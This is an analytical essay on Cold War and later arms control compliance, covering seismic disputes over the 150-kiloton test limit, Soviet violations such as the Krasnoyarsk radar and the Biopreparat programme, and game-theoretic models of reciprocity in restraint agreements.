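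Foreign seismic stations could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits. The highest limit restricted American weapons designers the least, and the treaty did not take effect for nearly two years. In the meantime, the designers tested warheads two to seven times larger than the limit, and they assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. Nixon, who resigned a month after the summit, needed a success, but there is little sign that voters were asking for this treaty.

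The treaty was not ratified until 1990. Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the smaller agreement. Reagan didn't want a complete ban, and his administration said that it could not verify even the existing limit. Both countries still said they were complying, and together they carried out about 500 underground explosions during this period.

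### Whether the Soviet tests were too large

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The dispute was largely about rock. To estimate the size of an explosion, seismologists first measure its magnitude from the waves that reach distant stations, and then convert this into a yield, the energy released, with a formula of the form

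M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from past explosions of known size.

The Americans had worked out their constants mainly from tests in Nevada, where the rock deep below the surface is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet test sites lets more of that energy through, so a bomb in Kazakhstan produces a larger signal than the same bomb in Nevada and, without a correction, looks more powerful than it is. The Americans had seen the same problem in Alaska in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device.

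When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government denied exceeding the limit. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. The remaining error made some legal tests look like violations.

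Officials also misread the uncertainty in the method. With the correct formula, 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test which measured 150 might therefore really be 300, as if a cheat could count on this. In fact a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. Combining different kinds of seismic wave would have narrowed the range further. If one method is accurate to within a factor K, then Z independent methods together are accurate to within

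F = K^(1/√Z)

so two methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give 1.6 between them, and three give 1.5.

The Soviet Union very probably kept to the 150-kiloton limit, although the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that it did not. Most of the tests that seemed too large took place at one site, Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan. An error about that site's geology would also produce a cluster of high readings there, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blame the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. Heritage argues that the Carter administration introduced the correction for geology to avoid confronting Moscow. Using the best estimate of that correction, van der Vink and Paine find that a few Soviet tests still come out above 150 kilotons, but by no more than random error would explain. Heritage is a conservative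 think tank and Paine worked for an environmental group involved in test-ban verification, so neither side was neutral.

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an American technique called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site. For the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation. Seismic measurements from distant Soviet stations, the method the Reagan administration considered unreliable, gave 140. The State Department announced that the test had complied.

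The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September.

### Semipalatinsk, 1989

By then the Soviet government was under pressure from its own citizens. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests near Semipalatinsk, a city in Kazakhstan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet legislature and later won a seat, used a television appearance to call a protest meeting. The Nevada–Semipalatinsk movement, named after the American and Soviet test sites, grew out of that meeting.

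Within a few months, the Soviet government was no longer insulated from public pressure. Censorship had loosened enough for people to learn about the leaks, those living near the Semipalatinsk test site had strong reason to care, and in spring 1989 they could vote in the first contested national elections in Soviet history. The last test in Kazakhstan took place on 19 October 1989. Moscow planned to move testing to Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, but Boris Yeltsin campaigned against that as well, and the Soviet Union held its final test there a year later. The Kazakh government closed Semipalatinsk in August 1991.

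The protests stopped tests that the 1974 treaty allowed, though the protesters had a sympathetic leader. Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was a unilateral halt to testing in August 1985, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* in Physics Today. Reagan declined to join, and the Soviet military resumed testing after 19 months, but it held no more tests in Kazakhstan after 1989.

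A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. It has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but is not in force because the United States and China have never ratified it and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The big nuclear powers have observed a voluntary moratorium since the 1990s, but this is now in doubt. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that a different department is responsible for nuclear tests and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. According to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

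China is suspected of using Latter's old idea of muffling a bomb in a cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that American scientists set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise such a test. If Russia resumes testing, it will probably do so on Novaya Zemlya, far from any city the size of Semipalatinsk. Its government also no longer allows critics like Suleimenov to run against it.

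## What counts as compliance, and how the Soviet record looks

A government complies with an agreement when its behaviour matches what the agreement requires, whatever its reasons. A state with no use for poison gas complies with a ban on it as fully as one that would like to use it but refrains, so compliance alone doesn't show that an agreement changed a government's behaviour.

Compliance also differs from effectiveness, which is whether the agreement achieved what its makers wanted. The Soviet Union largely kept to the SALT I limits on missile launchers, but its stock of warheads grew quickly in the following years because the agreement did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry. Conversely, a government can break a rule without gaining much. International law partly accounts for this by entitling the other party to suspend or end the treaty over a material breach, which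 violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, but not over a lesser one.

### Easy promises

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, pointed out that governments keep most of their treaties although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that most breaches are closer to accidents than to cheating, and blamed vague wording, weak administration and sudden economic or social change. They favored discussion, technical help and openness as remedies, and thought threats did little good.

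Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras have probably switched to easier music, and she can't learn much by counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

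For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth: how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Suppose a state gains G by cheating before the other side reacts, and the other side then abandons the agreement for n periods, which costs the cheat L in each. If the state values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

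G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Their worked example is a treaty between two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%, with δ set at 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment, which brings the sum in brackets to 19, can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. Governments that can't or won't punish each other will therefore tend to sign shallow treaties, and their compliance will look excellent.

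SALT I was shallow in this sense, since its freeze on land-based launchers stopped nothing that either side was then building. SALT II would have allowed 40% more land-based missiles with several warheads, and 50 to 70% more nuclear weapons in total. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range warheads by about 40%, were deeper. But they doubt that anyone can say how much deeper, because the Soviet government that would otherwise have built those weapons was disappearing.

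High compliance rates are therefore weak evidence that governments can comply with demanding agreements. A single agreement can be more informative if there is some evidence of what the government wanted to do and what it did.

### The agreements one by one

The table covers the main Soviet agreements that limited particular weapons or tests. "Who knew" refers to the conduct in the column before it.

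| Agreement | Obligation | What the Soviet Union did | Who knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No tests in the air, in space or under water; no debris across borders | Stopped such tests; some underground tests leaked debris abroad | Foreign governments that sampled the air | Treaty survived the complaints |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No development, production or stockpiling | Ran a huge secret programme | A small part of the leadership; the West in detail from 1989 | Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 |
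| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | No additional land-based launchers; a ceiling on submarine launchers | Largely complied; scrapped some old launchers late | Both governments, mainly from satellites | Both sides went on observing it after 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences at one site; new warning radars only on the country's edge | Kept to one site; built a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk | The Politburo; the United States from 1983 | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
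| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | No underground tests above 150 kilotons | Very probably complied | Both governments had seismic readings but disagreed about them | Both sides ratified it in 1990 |
| SALT II (1979, never in force) | Ceilings on launchers and limits on new missiles | Disputed | Both governments, mainly from satellites | The United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Destroy all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Destroyed its own; kept quiet about some it had given to allies | The allies concerned; the West from 1990 | Successor states later destroyed the allies' missiles |

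Much of the argument about this record began in January 1984, when the White House published a list of Soviet violations. *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a newspaper explainer from the time, says the White House accused Moscow of violating five provisions and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more. The Federation of American Scientists answered that few of the charges could be proved, and that even if all of them were true they would matter little, because the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that were very hard to find.

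Some of the charges remain unsettled. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) states that Moscow promised to observe SALT II and did not, but the Pentagon's handbook contradicts this claim. Washington also complained that the Soviets had moved some missile-defence radar equipment to Gomel, in Belarus, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The Soviets had destroyed it by early 1990.

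The Soviet Union kept to the central limit of the ABM Treaty. It had only one missile defence system, around Moscow, with 100 interceptors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* quotes a 1989 report on Soviet military power, which concluded that an attacker could overwhelm the system by sending more warheads than it could handle.

### The SS-23 missiles

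The INF Treaty was by far the most demanding agreement in the table. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it, more than twice as many as the United States, while foreign inspectors watched. The Soviet missiles included the SS-23, a mobile missile that Soviet officials said could fly only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev included it anyway, which angered his generals.

In early 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet government replied that it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, which bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The George H. W. Bush administration accused the Soviets of negotiating in bad faith, and wanted to know whether they had kept control of the missiles or supplied nuclear warheads for them.

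If the transfers were genuine, the Soviet Union probably complied with the text. The treaty also did not cover West Germany's Pershing 1a missiles, but everybody knew about those, and the West German government publicly promised during the talks to scrap them. The Soviet negotiators said nothing about the transferred SS-23s. These missiles were too few to matter much militarily, but American senators who had voted for the treaty believing that the SS-23 would disappear had reason to feel deceived.

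### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build radars to warn of a missile attack, but new ones had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. A warning radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The negotiators cared about radars because they were the slowest part of a missile defence to build. A government could make interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, while a large radar took five to seven years to build and was impossible to hide from satellites.

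In the late 1970s the Soviet warning network had a gap towards the north-east. A radar at Norilsk, in the far north, would have filled it legally, but builders would have had to work on permafrost without proper road or rail connections. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) draws on the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolai Detinov. They recall that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards an easier site near Krasnoyarsk, in southern Siberia, and that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". The government prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

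The Politburo approved the plan, reportedly in 1979. According to Koch and colleagues, former Soviet officials say the leadership knew the site would violate the treaty, but expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat the violation as a technicality. But American analysts did not notice the radar until July 1983, although construction had probably begun in 1981 or 1982 and one of the two main buildings would eventually stand more than 80 metres high.

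The United States complained that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private body that handled disputes under the treaty. The Soviet delegates said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge it until it was switched on. This explanation was unconvincing. The radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and it pointed towards the horizon, where missiles would appear, rather than up at the sky.

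American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. Some at the Pentagon thought the Soviets had chosen the site so that the radar could direct a nationwide missile defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar was mainly meant to detect and track missiles, and closed the last gap in the warning network. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, notes that the agency also correctly explained why the Soviets had chosen the site, which was cheaper and close to transport, but its report stayed secret until 2000. In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to show the site to American congressmen. They took more than 1,000 photographs and decided that the radar was poorly suited both to tracking satellites and to running a missile defence.

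By then Soviet officials were admitting the breach to one another. Vitaly Katayev, who handled arms control for the Central Committee's defence department, wrote in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty (Katayev, 1986). Eleven months later six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987), a paper on what to ask for in return for giving up the radar. They suggested halting construction for more than a year if the United States did the same at a radar it was building in Britain. As a last resort, they would remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviet government publicly made a similar offer in July 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to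 Dismantle Radar Facility*).

President Reagan refused these deals and insisted that the radar be demolished, but he did little to punish the breach. *The State Department and Arms Control* (Lind 1989) describes how the Pentagon wanted to declare a material breach, while the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. Reagan did not declare one. In March 1987 he said that compliance with old agreements was essential before there could be new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty that December. His administration did later make the long-range missile treaty, which Gorbachev badly wanted, conditional on the radar's demolition.

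In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The following month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty and that the country's leaders had needed some time to learn the whole truth about it. But Shevardnadze had signed a paper on bargaining over the radar two years earlier. By February 1993 workers had cut the larger building from nineteen storeys to five, and Russia had asked for permission to convert the rest into a furniture factory.

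### The biological weapons programme

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s it had lost interest in them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) cites a scientist from the programme who said the high command had considered closing it. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because until 1964 the country's leaders had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

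The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did most to change this. He advised the Politburo on science, knew what Western laboratories were beginning to do with genes, and saw that the quickest way to get money for Soviet biology was to promise weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas doesn't vouch for the quotation, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a co-author interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov mattered most. General Yefim Smirnov argued for the programme within the General Staff. The leadership agreed to it sometime between 1969 and 1971, as President Nixon was closing down the American programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 while expanding its own programme.

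Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which was officially developing civilian medicines. Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the ministries of defence, health and agriculture, the Academy of Sciences, the Central Committee and the KGB all took part. One institute specialised in bacteria and another in viruses, and a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was ready to produce anthrax by the ton. Scientists tried to make anthrax and plague resistant to several antibiotics at once, but the weapons the military stockpiled used older strains that had not been genetically modified.

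The security services hid the purpose of the work even from many of the people doing it. At the virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had clearance covering offensive weapons. Others were told they were working on defences or ordinary medicine, though some must have guessed the real purpose.

In 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the US government suspected an accident but could not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, and a vaccine factory looks much like a weapons factory from above.

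Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the whole system. The internal Soviet papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry cautiously proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and exchanging some information. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all previous Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee officials, one of them Katayev, complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such things to the fifteen people who received his draft.

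On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a misleading summary of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners, and says that Gorbachev's role before then is unclear. Gorbachev almost certainly knew something, because the Politburo had been discussing since 1986 how to get rid of the stockpiles. The August after the protest, Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

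Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and ordered an end to it in April. Alibek defected later that year. But the Russian military blocked visits to its laboratories, and Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin senior officials again claimed the work had always been defensive. All the official Soviet records that Zilinskas knew of were still secret, and most of his witnesses had worked in Biopreparat, without access to top-level decisions. The evidence that the Soviet Union broke the Convention is overwhelming, but nobody outside Russia knows what the generals meant to do with the weapons.

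### Why it kept some limits and broke others

The Soviet government largely kept the missile limits but broke the ban on biological weapons. Secrecy at home can't explain the difference, because the government was almost equally secretive about everything military. During the SALT talks, a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. Secrecy did make the biological programme easier to continue once it had started, because no newspaper could investigate Sverdlovsk, no legislature could question the budget, and the few officials who knew about the programme could mislead those who didn't.

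Whether a government complies depends more on how much it has to give up than on how important the weapons are. The Soviet Union found SALT I easy to comply with because the agreement left its missile programmes mostly intact, even though long-range missiles were its most valuable weapons. It broke the ban on biological weapons, which were among those its generals valued least. The Krasnoyarsk site saved money and trouble but, if Savelyev and Detinov are right, had no military advantage over Norilsk. The INF Treaty is the exception, since it required the Soviet Union to give up a lot and the government still destroyed its missiles, but by then Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West.

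As an explanation for Soviet compliance, verification fits the record best. The Soviet Union largely complied where satellites and seismometers could detect violations, and cheated on an enormous scale where they couldn't. The biological weapons programme provides more direct evidence. In 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the stockpiles because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. It set deadlines for destroying the weapons and the machines that filled them, though the military kept pushing the deadlines back. Research, which was much easier to hide, continued.

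This explanation has two problems. First, the lack of inspections gave the United States the same opportunity to cheat on the Convention, but it destroyed its biological weapons anyway, so a government also needs a reason to cheat. Second, the Soviets built the Krasnoyarsk radar expecting the Americans to see it, but misjudged how Washington would react. Detection deters a government only if the government expects something unpleasant to follow, a point Downs and colleagues make by citing *After Detection—What?*, a 1961 article by the American strategist Fred Iklé.

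The record is also biased, because violations of unverified promises are harder to detect. Satellites would probably have revealed extra missile silos, so we can be fairly sure there were few or none. But the West learned the scale of the biological programme only because Pasechnik defected. If the Soviet Union had secretly broken another unverified promise and nobody had defected, we would still count it as compliant.

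### The sceptics

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that serious arms control agreements are "achievable only between states who do not need them". In his view, hostile states build weapons because they want things that the other side won't give them. They won't give up weapons that matter to those goals, so they will either sign trivial agreements or break serious ones. Once the hostility fades, they can agree on real cuts but no longer have much need to.

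The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington, has developed this argument, especially about authoritarian governments. Koch and colleagues, writing for the institute, studied German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. They conclude that authoritarian regimes are more likely to cheat because they are secretive, have little respect for law and answer to nobody. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, also published by the institute, Dodge (2026) argues that America's adversaries ignore treaties whenever it suits them, while the United States observes even their "spirit". Her examples include the rapid growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal after 1972.

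That growth is better evidence that SALT I was ineffective than that the Soviet Union broke it. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose four cases in which a government had cheated, so they can't show how often authoritarian governments cheat compared with democracies. Germany was a democracy for most of the 1920s, while it was evading the Treaty of Versailles. The United States, also a democracy, built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although Downs and colleagues give the Washington Naval Treaty's limit for such ships as 33,000. These excesses were small compared with Biopreparat, though, and a democracy would have found it much harder to hide such a program for twenty years.

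Gray also has to account for limits that the Soviet Union kept while relations were hostile. It stopped testing in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it signed SALT I in the same month that Nixon mined the harbours of its ally North Vietnam. In 1986, when Soviet officials were privately considering a faster series of nuclear tests, they wrote that the 150-kiloton limit "will be respected". The document, which appears in Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, was not meant for foreigners, so it is hard to dismiss as propaganda. But it also gives sceptics some support, because it lists plans to begin deploying missile defences around important cities and industrial centres by 1995, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden. The Soviet Union collapsed before then, so we don't know whether it would have deployed them.

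Gray could reply that the limits that survived the worst years were shallow, and Downs and colleagues would largely agree. The deepest one, the INF Treaty, came when the Cold War was ending, as he would expect. He is probably right that bitter enemies rarely give up weapons they badly want, but he underrates what they can gain from modest limits. Detinov later explained that the Soviet leaders accepted the ABM Treaty because their own technology wasn't ready and they could not afford to race the United States in interceptors and offensive missiles at once. They didn't share the American theory that missile defences were destabilising. Nixon had announced plans for twelve missile defence sites in 1969. Under the treaty the Americans built one and closed it within months, and the Soviet Union never built a second.

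## Restraint kept up by reciprocity

A government caught breaking an arms control agreement may lose the agreement, though it faces no court or police force. Reciprocity means keeping to a limit only as long as the other side does. An agreement can last on this basis even if neither government trusts the other and no voter has heard of it. Both governments must prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, and each must expect the other to notice a breach and respond.

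### A game with many rounds

Game theorists model this as a choice that two states make again and again. In each round, say a year, each state either holds back or builds weapons. The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Build** | 5 | 1 |

If they play only once, building pays more whatever the other does. Both therefore build and get 1, although both could have had 3.

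Repetition changes this, because each state can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now. Suppose both hold back until the other builds, and then build in every later round. As in the tariff example from Downs and colleagues, each state multiplies a payoff by a discount factor δ for every round it has to wait. Holding back forever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

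5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

The first sum is at least as large as the second when δ is 0.5 or more. So a state that values next year at least half as much as this year will hold back out of self-interest.

This assumes that the other side sees the cheating after one round. If it goes unseen for L rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before the race begins, and restraint requires

δ^L ≥ 0.5

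With δ at 0.9, restraint holds when cheating takes six rounds to detect (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not when it takes seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). Restraint is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if detected after six rounds and 30.9 if detected after seven. Satellites and inspectors help in this model by shortening the detection delay, L.

The threshold of 0.5 is the gain from cheating over mutual restraint (5 − 3) divided by the gain from cheating over an arms race (5 − 1). An agreement is much sturdier when there is little to gain by cheating. If the payoff from cheating were only 3.5, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and restraint would survive a delay of 15 rounds. If the payoff were 9, restraint would survive a delay of only two rounds. And if one successful cheat could decide the contest permanently, as some people expect of a lead in AI, there would be no later rounds in which to punish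 it.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the game will end. If a leader with a δ of 0.95 comes to think that the agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year for unrelated reasons, the effective δ falls to about 0.86, and the longest tolerable delay falls from thirteen rounds to four. In theory, a known final round is even worse. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both states cheat in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round.

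The model can't explain how restraint begins. A permanent arms race is also stable in the model, because neither state gains by holding back alone. The rule of answering any breach with an endless race would also be dangerous when evidence of a breach is poor. If the United States had followed it in the 1970s, the Air Force's misreading of Soviet test yields would have ended the 150-kiloton limit. In practice, governments usually complain first and retaliate in proportion.

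The payoffs above assume that each state would like to cheat, but any limit that lasts may do so because neither state wants more weapons. If the payoff for building alone were 2 instead of 5, a state would hold back without being threatened, simply because it had no use for more weapons. An outside observer could not distinguish this case from one in which the two states deter each other.

### The cuts of 1964

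Nuclear weapons get their explosive power from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would make a quarter less enriched uranium and shut four reactors that made plutonium. He argued that, even without an agreement, the country should not stockpile arms beyond its needs.

On 20 April, after an exchange of private letters, Johnson and Khrushchev announced further steps. The American cuts now came to 40% for enriched uranium and 20% for plutonium. Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce production of uranium for weapons over the next several years. Britain announced its own cuts the next day. The governments signed nothing and arranged no inspections. Khrushchev called the method "mutual example".

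The United States probably cut its production of nuclear weapons material more because it had more than it needed than because the Soviet Union was also making cuts. It stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and never resumed, although it had no good way of checking the Soviet cuts and the Soviet Union went on making such uranium until the late 1980s. If American restraint had depended on Soviet restraint, the United States would have cared more about this. Khrushchev's announcement of the Soviet cuts may still have helped Johnson defend the American ones against critics at home.

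### The 1991 initiatives

The pledges that George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev exchanged in the autumn of 1991 went much further. They mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Boris Yeltsin extended the Soviet pledges in January 1992.

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledged** | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines; take bombers off alert | Destroy nuclear shells, mines and short-range missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from ships; take bombers off alert; destroy a third of the naval stock and half of the air force's |
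| **Carried out** | Withdrew the weapons by mid-1992; dismantled the last artillery shell in 2003 | Moved tactical warheads from the other republics to Russia by May 1992; says it has cut the total by about three-quarters |
| **Never verified** | How many warheads it dismantled | How many it destroyed, and whether the army kept some |

Estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia's current stockpile at about 1,794, and in March the US military put it at no more than 2,000. Even if these estimates are far off, Russia got rid of most of its tactical warheads without foreign inspectors counting them.

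Reciprocity explains how this episode began better than it explains what followed. Gorbachev probably wouldn't have announced his list if Bush hadn't gone first. But Bush hadn't made the main American withdrawals conditional on a Soviet response. A coup against Gorbachev had failed that August, and Bush was worried about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. The US Army also had little use for nuclear shells in Germany once the Warsaw Pact was gone. Gorbachev had similar reasons to want Soviet warheads back in Russia.

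The American response to later doubts about Russia supports the same conclusion. US officials have complained since at least 2004 that Russia had not fully kept its promises, particularly those about its ground forces, yet for years the United States did not rebuild what it had scrapped. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the navy now plans to field a nuclear-capable sea-launched cruise missile by 2032, and that a Senate committee wants new ground-launched tactical weapons. Together these would undo much of what Bush pledged. If this is retaliation for Russian conduct, it has been very slow, and the Pentagon is also planning for China.

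### The Russian–Chinese border

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and the Soviet Union then stationed dozens of divisions near it. Gorbachev began to withdraw them in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two governments agreed on where most of the border ran. The 1996 agreement between China, Russia and three Central Asian states limited military exercises near the border and required notice of large ones. The 1997 agreement added the troop ceiling, limits on tanks, artillery and aircraft, yearly exchanges of data, and inspections.

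The 100-kilometre strip burdens Russia more than China. Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and long stretches of the Trans-Siberian Railway lie inside it, so the Russian army cannot easily put its garrisons elsewhere. But Russia had made most of its force reductions before it accepted a ceiling, because it could not afford the larger force and no longer expected a war with China.

Since 2022 Russia has gone further and sent many of its Far Eastern troops to fight in Ukraine. The ceiling did not require this, and a government that feared a Chinese build-up is unlikely to have done it. So the agreement probably hasn't kept either country from doing what it wanted for years now. Its inspections may matter more than its ceiling, because they would give some warning if relations worsened again.

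### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in January 1991, and under it each country tells the other every 1 January which sites are covered, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Diplomats hand over the lists in Islamabad and New Delhi at the same time, so neither country has to go first. The January 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026).

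India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations eight months after they fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, when Indian air strikes reached deep into Pakistan. That April, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India had suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus between the two countries, and Pakistan had threatened to suspend all its agreements with India. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) describes relations as still in a "deep freeze" on the day of the exchange.

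The ban on attacks apparently held too. During the fighting, rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation from any Pakistani facility.

India and Pakistan would each gain almost nothing by cheating on this agreement. An attack on a reactor could spread fallout across the region and provoke a nuclear reply, with or without a treaty. The lists they exchange also reveal little, because neither side checks them, and each reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one. The exchange itself is reciprocal, since India would surely stop handing over its list if Pakistan did. The agreement's obscurity probably helps it last as well. India's government could satisfy an angry public by suspending the water treaty, but few Indians would have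 noticed if it had kept back a list of reactors.

### Telling reciprocity from contentment

The governments that kept these four limits gave up little by doing so, so the limits are weak evidence that the threat of retaliation can hold back a government that badly wants to build a weapon. Better evidence would be a record of leaders turning down a weapon they wanted because the other side would match it. The ABM Treaty comes closest, if Detinov is right that the Soviet leaders accepted it partly to avoid a race they couldn't afford.

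A government's response when the other side doesn't hold back can also indicate whether its own restraint depended on reciprocity. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was evidently conditional, since it ended after Reagan declined to join. This test can mislead, though, because even a government content not to build more weapons would start if its rival's new ones threatened it.

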